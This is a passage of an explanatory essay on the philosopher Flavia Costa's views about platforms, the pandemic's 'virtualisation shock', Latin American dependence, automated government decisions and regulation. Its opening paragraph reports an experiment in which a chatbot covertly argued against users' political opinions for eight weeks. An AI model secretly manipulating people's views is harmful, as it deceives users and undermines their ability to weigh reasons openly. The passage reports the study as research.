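A newer experiment found a weaker effect from hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. People may have raised the subject too seldom for the covert method to work. Even so, the result poses a difficulty for the view of people as black boxes, because they were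 moved far more by open argument, which treats them as able to weigh reasons. The experiment did not test whether years of living with such systems alter people's habits or their idea of themselves.

### Moods and unanswered messages

Costa's remarks on emotion are more speculative. She told Santorcuato that the climate crisis is partly a crisis of the emotional climate, and that people in a networked society live under constant tension. Feelings spread by contagion and can set off "emotional runs", like bank runs. She says these help cause stock market panics and sudden changes in opinion and fashion. She thinks social scientists should return to studying the mass phenomena that occupied their nineteenth-century predecessors.

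Emotions spread online, at least weakly. For *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) changed the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for a week without asking them. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts immediately made people sadder and angrier. Both results concern individuals reading a feed. An emotional run would be collective, with each reaction provoking the next, and experiments that assign people to separate groups are badly suited to detecting one.

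The other burden Costa describes is "communicational debt", the feeling of always owing somebody an answer to an email or a message. She thinks it has grown since the pandemic. She suggests that people who reach the limits of their nervous system may begin to function differently without breaking down. In December 2026 she told an audience that we are "successful borderlines", adapted to the new technical environment, according to de la Rosa in *Flavia Costa en el Ciclo Pilares*. There is no evidence for this as a diagnosis of whole populations.

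The debt itself is easier to study. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week and as often as they liked for another. Participants felt less stressed in the restricted week. Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, asked 467 people to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks but left calls and texts working. Attention, mood and mental health improved on average. Only about a quarter of the participants, all of whom had volunteered, kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days.

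## Why does she think platform companies have too much power, and what does she propose?

People who find it hard to put their phones down also have practical reasons to keep them, since banks, employers and schools increasingly assume that everyone has one. Costa treats this dependence as a question of power. In her July 2024 conversation with Santorcuato, she argues that the large technology companies deal directly with each person worldwide, bypassing the social institutions that might otherwise stand between an individual and a much stronger party.

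### Five layers of the internet

In Costa and Santorcuato, Costa divides the internet into five layers and says the biggest companies operate vertically, across all five. Google is the clearest example.

| Layer | What Costa includes | Google's presence |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Undersea cables, cloud infrastructure, satellites | Google Cloud; the Firmina cable from the United States to Argentina |
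| Hardware | Internet hubs, household devices | Pixel phones, Nest devices |
| Software | The TCP/IP protocol, browsers, email, apps | Android, Chrome, Gmail |
| Content | Audio, text and video | The videos on YouTube |
| Organisers of content | Services that organise the content | Google Search, YouTube recommendations |

A company that works in several layers can use its position in one to protect its position in another. An Android phone, for instance, usually comes with Chrome, which sends searches to Google unless the owner changes the setting.

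Few other companies fit the description so well. Meta has cables and huge social networks, but most people reach those networks on phones that run Apple's or Google's software. Amazon has long been the largest seller of cloud computing but has no comparable social network. Nobody owns TCP/IP, the open standard that lets computers on the internet exchange data. Costa therefore slightly overstates the case, though the largest companies have grown in the direction she describes.

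### A dispute with Google

Costa gives the example of a person who has a problem with Google, which she says expects them to settle it alone, by suing. She contrasts this with the Enlightenment, when liberalism freed Europeans from some of the weight of religion and inherited rank. Sending individuals into the "Babel" of the platforms without any mediation, she argues, abandons them to something unimaginably large.

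The journalist Kashmir Hill reported a case of this kind in the *New York Times* in 2022. During the pandemic, a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's infection because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His Android phone copied them to Google's cloud, where software flagged them as child abuse material, and Google closed his account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to reopen the account. He learned that a lawsuit might cost about $7,000 and decided against it.

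The man dealt with one company in several layers, so a single decision cut him off from all of them. But people sometimes have help when they challenge a platform company. In 2010 a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, complained to his country's data protection agency that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about his debts. The agency ordered Google to remove the links, Google challenged the order, and in 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled against it. Costeja had the support of a public body, which is the sort of mediation Costa finds missing.

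### Google and Meta in court

In August 2024, two weeks after Costa spoke to Santorcuato, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Google handled about 90 per cent of these searches in the United States. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. These deals come close to the mechanism Costa describes, because Google used agreements about hardware and software to protect a service that organises content. They also show a limit to Google's reach, since it had to pay Apple for access to the iPhone.

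Mehta's remedy in September 2025 was milder than the government wanted. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. But he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

Meta won its case in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg found that the Federal Trade Commission had not shown that the company currently held a monopoly in personal social networking. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They spent much of the rest watching videos like those on TikTok and YouTube, so Boasberg counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors. The Commission appealed in January 2026.

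The Meta ruling counts against any claim that a single company controls each kind of service, but it does less damage to Costa's wider argument. Someone who leaves Instagram for TikTok has changed companies, but both record what users watch and use it to choose what to show them next. In antitrust cases, courts consider whether customers have alternatives in a particular market. Costa is concerned with whether people have any say over the systems they live with, and they could have very little even when several platforms compete.

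### The virtualisation shock

Costa thinks the pandemic took away much of the choice people still had. She calls the sudden move of work, school and social life onto digital platforms the "virtualisation shock", a phrase Pugliese was already using in a 2022 review of *Tecnoceno*. In La Voz's *La era del Tecnoceno*, Costa says the web of data, algorithms and platforms behind much of social life expanded enormously during the pandemic. She told Santorcuato that a technical change can benefit a community and later become an imposition. She thinks that since the shock, people no longer decide how much digital communication affects their lives.

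The shock was real. Zoom meetings went from about 10 million participants a day in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, but it is less clear whether the shock lasted. When Meta dismissed 11,000 employees in November 2022, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that he had wrongly expected the surge in online activity to be permanent, and said that online commerce had returned to its earlier trend. According to 2023 figures from the agency We Are Social, which Costa cites in her essay on the Technocene, people aged 16 to 64 in Chile, Brazil and Argentina spend between eight and a half and nine hours a day online. But the agency's figure for Brazil was already above nine hours in January 2020. The pandemic probably changed what people had to do online more than how long they spent there.

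*Vidas artificiales* extends the argument to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. In Tejada Gómez's summary, the pandemic made social life produce extraordinary amounts of data and left many activities dependent on platforms, which then helped generative AI spread. Costa therefore treats generative AI as part of an economic, political and cultural history, not as a sudden arrival or an autonomous intelligence.

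The shock of the pandemic may help to explain why so many people adopted generative AI so quickly, but it does not explain how engineers were able to build it. People who had spent two years working and studying through a screen could easily start using ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022. But Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on material from before the pandemic.

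### Superintelligence and the "AI wars"

In the "AI wars" of the book's subtitle, the United States, China and large corporations compete over infrastructure, data, computing capacity and knowledge. Tejada Gómez stresses that the algorithms depend on minerals, energy, data centres, workers and capital.

The book also addresses the dispute over superintelligence, the most advanced AI imaginable. Costa's August 2026 essay in Revista Anfibia opens with the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to ban its development until there was broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controlled, as well as strong public support. The essay's introduction also presents the view that superintelligence is a futuristic fantasy and a self-interested exaggeration. According to Tejada Gómez, Costa holds that nobody knows whether it will arrive. She prefers to look at what people can already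 observe, including economic concentration, more surveillance and states that regulate too slowly.

In her public statements in late 2026, she keeps to this middle position. "We are not in an abyss; we are on a path with dangers," she told Fernández Irusta (2026) in *No estamos en un abismo; estamos en un camino con peligros*, an interview for the newspaper *La Nación*. She was blunter about military uses, which she called extremely dangerous in Los Andes' *El desarrollo de la IA aplicado a la guerra es peligrosísimo*. De la Rosa reported that in December she spoke publicly about the risks of AI, the concentration of power and the difficulty of governing the technology.

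### Latin America as a supplier

Costa told Santorcuato that Latin America is still a "third world" supplier in a neocolonial model. Her examples are lithium, from the area shared by Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, and the outsourced workers who write software and train AI systems. Santorcuato, rather than Costa, brought up data, citing Ulises Mejías and Nick Couldry's theory of "data colonialism", but Costa's essay on the Technocene does list data alongside rare minerals among the things companies extract. She sees the same pattern in universities, where the region supplies cases and conflicts to study and the theory comes from the north.

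Política Argentina's *Inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises a more precise account of this dependence by the Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap. The large companies own clouds, algorithms, data and knowledge that other firms, universities and states need to develop their own technology. A country can therefore train programmers and attract data centres while becoming more dependent. Rikap calls the idea that AI will bring development "completely wrong", and she criticises President Javier Milei's plan to make Argentina a world centre for AI.

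Lithium is the weakest of Costa's examples. Most of it goes into batteries, especially for electric cars, so it has more to do with the energy transition than with platforms. Australia, a rich country, mined more lithium in 2024 than Chile and Argentina combined, so exporting the mineral does not by itself put a country in a colonial position.

Latin America also has a platform giant, Mercado Libre, which began in Argentina in 1999. It runs a huge online marketplace and a payment service that uses customers' data to decide whom to lend to. The lender that found Marta could easily be a local company. But Mercado Libre buys much of its computing from Amazon and Google, which fits Rikap's argument.

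### Automated decisions and democracy

Costa's most serious charge is that "certain powers" want to replace democracy with an automated system. She told Santorcuato that this, more than the much-discussed crisis of democracy, is the real issue. She did not say who these powers were, which makes the charge hard to test.

A volume on democracy from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2026) mentions that Romania appointed an AI as an honorary adviser in 2023 and that Albania made one its anti-corruption minister. The volume describes AI as part of a technological system that aims to empty democracy of its meaning. The two appointments are poor evidence for such a large claim, because the Romanian system's task was to collect citizens' opinions from social media, and the decree on the Albanian "minister" made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for it.

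Automation has done more damage in routine administration. From 2015 the Australian government used software to compare the income welfare recipients had reported with averages from their tax records, and then demanded money back. The scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The software was simple, and the fault lay with the ministers and officials who relied on it. Legal challenges helped to end the scheme, and a royal commission later condemned it. Robodebt supports Costa's fear that calculation can replace judgement, although democratic institutions eventually stopped the scheme.

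The change has gone further in the news, where ranking software now makes many of the decisions editors once made about which stories to feature prominently. The experiments on X suggest that the software's ranking has some political effect.

### Technology or its owners?

One objection to talking about an "automated system" is that somebody owns it. A word like "Technocene" could shift blame from the people who profit from machines to the machines themselves. The historian Jason Moore and the Argentine sociologist Maristella Svampa instead use the term "Capitalocene", meaning an age of capitalism. They argue that the Industrial Revolution was more than a change in technology because it grew out of particular relations of production, including an earlier accumulation of capital and the exploitation of enslaved people.

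Costa replies that the two terms are compatible because each identifies a different place to act. "Technocene" points to the technologies themselves, and "Capitalocene" to capitalist social relations. Researchers can work on both in parallel, and she says her concern is the problem, not being right about the name. She also doubts that a classless society would be free of conflict, since people would still have different interests and share scarce resources.

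Her view has some historical support. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 belonged to the Soviet state, so a dangerous technology can get out of control without a capitalist owner. But in her reply she avoids a practical disagreement about what governments should do. A government can demand tests and safety rules if the trouble lies in how a system works. If the trouble is ownership, though, such rules may leave the company as powerful as before, and the government might have to break it up, tax it more heavily or build a public alternative. Costa's diagnosis is largely about ownership and size, but her remedies are mostly about rules and knowledge.

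### Laws that someone can enforce

Costa wants Latin American countries to build a common legal framework, plan together how to use their natural resources, and negotiate jointly over personal data. She thinks enforcement would probably be strongest at the regional level. She also thinks this work can begin without a grand treaty and needs only networks of specialists, scientists and policymakers who work in their own countries and stay in contact.

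In 2024 she pointed to Chile as an example, praising its new AI legislation and its law on "neurorights", which concern the privacy of the mind. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment and bought one of the company's headsets.

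When Costa spoke, the AI legislation was still a bill, which the government had sent to Congress two months earlier. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in 2025 and passed it to the Senate. Congress has also enacted a data protection law, published in December 2024, which creates an agency that can impose fines. The law is due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

Brazil has shown that a single country can sometimes make a platform comply. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked X nationwide after the company defied orders to suspend accounts and failed to name a legal representative. X complied, paid its fines and returned in October. Critics saw the orders as censorship, and a state strong enough to discipline a platform can also misuse that strength. But Brazil's market is far larger than Uruguay's or Bolivia's, and smaller countries like these have the most to gain from acting together.

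### Accidents, black boxes and maps

Costa also proposes a "philosophy of the accident", an idea she takes from the French thinker Paul Virilio. He wrote that whoever invents the train also invents the derailment, and Costa asks what accidents come with AI. She has tried to bring the question into government. *Desafíos e impactos de la inteligencia artificial* (Costa, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023), a study for the University of Buenos Aires and Argentina's cabinet office, had a team on risk and safety.

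Aviation offers a good model. Under international rules, investigators look for the causes of a crash to prevent another, and leave blame to the courts. Costa adds that investigations give a country its own knowledge of the technology it uses. The method would suit a wrongly closed account or a market crash set off by trading algorithms. It is harder to apply to a slow change, such as growing dependence on platforms, because there is no specific site to examine and no obvious moment to begin an investigation.

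Investigators also need access, and Costa wants to open the "black boxes" that companies and states keep closed, sometimes in the name of security. Publishing code achieves only part of this. Twitter, now X, released some of its recommendation code in 2023, but not the data needed to reproduce a user's feed. Costa also foresees machines that hold information whose origin nobody can trace. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by testing what a system does, as the researchers did when they switched users between X's two feeds.

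Her plan to map the physical internet is easier to carry out. The maps would cover cables, servers, satellites and mines, along with the energy they use and the waste they leave. Costa says engineers and officials often have this information already, but social scientists seldom use it. The maps could be directly useful in politics, because a cable landing or data centre is on some country's territory even when its owner is in California.

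She wants social scientists to understand digital tools as well as astronomers understand their telescopes. She told Santorcuato that social scientists, not Google or its engineers, should know what society is like today, and should find out if they don't. She suggests that social science has held back for theoretical, ethical and methodological reasons that did not restrain private companies. Some of that restraint is worth keeping, because university researchers should not want the freedom to experiment on people without their consent, as the Facebook study of emotional contagion did.

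### The biohacker

Costa's figure of resistance is the biohacker, who appears in the subtitle of *Tecnoceno*. She compares the biohacker to the protagonist of *Blade Runner*, someone who works inside a system and knows its tools but can act on a logic other than the government's or the market's. The biohacker combines biological information with computing, and is interested in cryptography and in moving anonymously online and in the street. Dewey-Hagborg's sprays for hiding DNA are an example of this kind of work. Costa grants that hackers are not always admirable and that her version is a romantic one. She hopes such people could help others deal with companies far too large for them.

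Very few people have the skills this remedy requires, and Costa herself objects that platforms leave individuals on their own. Her answer is that people need to organise in networks, and patients with diabetes have shown how that can work. In the 2010s some of them, including Dana Lewis in Seattle, wrote software that connected their glucose sensors to their insulin pumps and adjusted the dose automatically. They relied on a security flaw in older pumps that let them send commands the maker had never intended. They and other volunteers shared their code and instructions for free. In January 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that a non-profit organisation had developed from one of these home-made systems for people who could not build their own.
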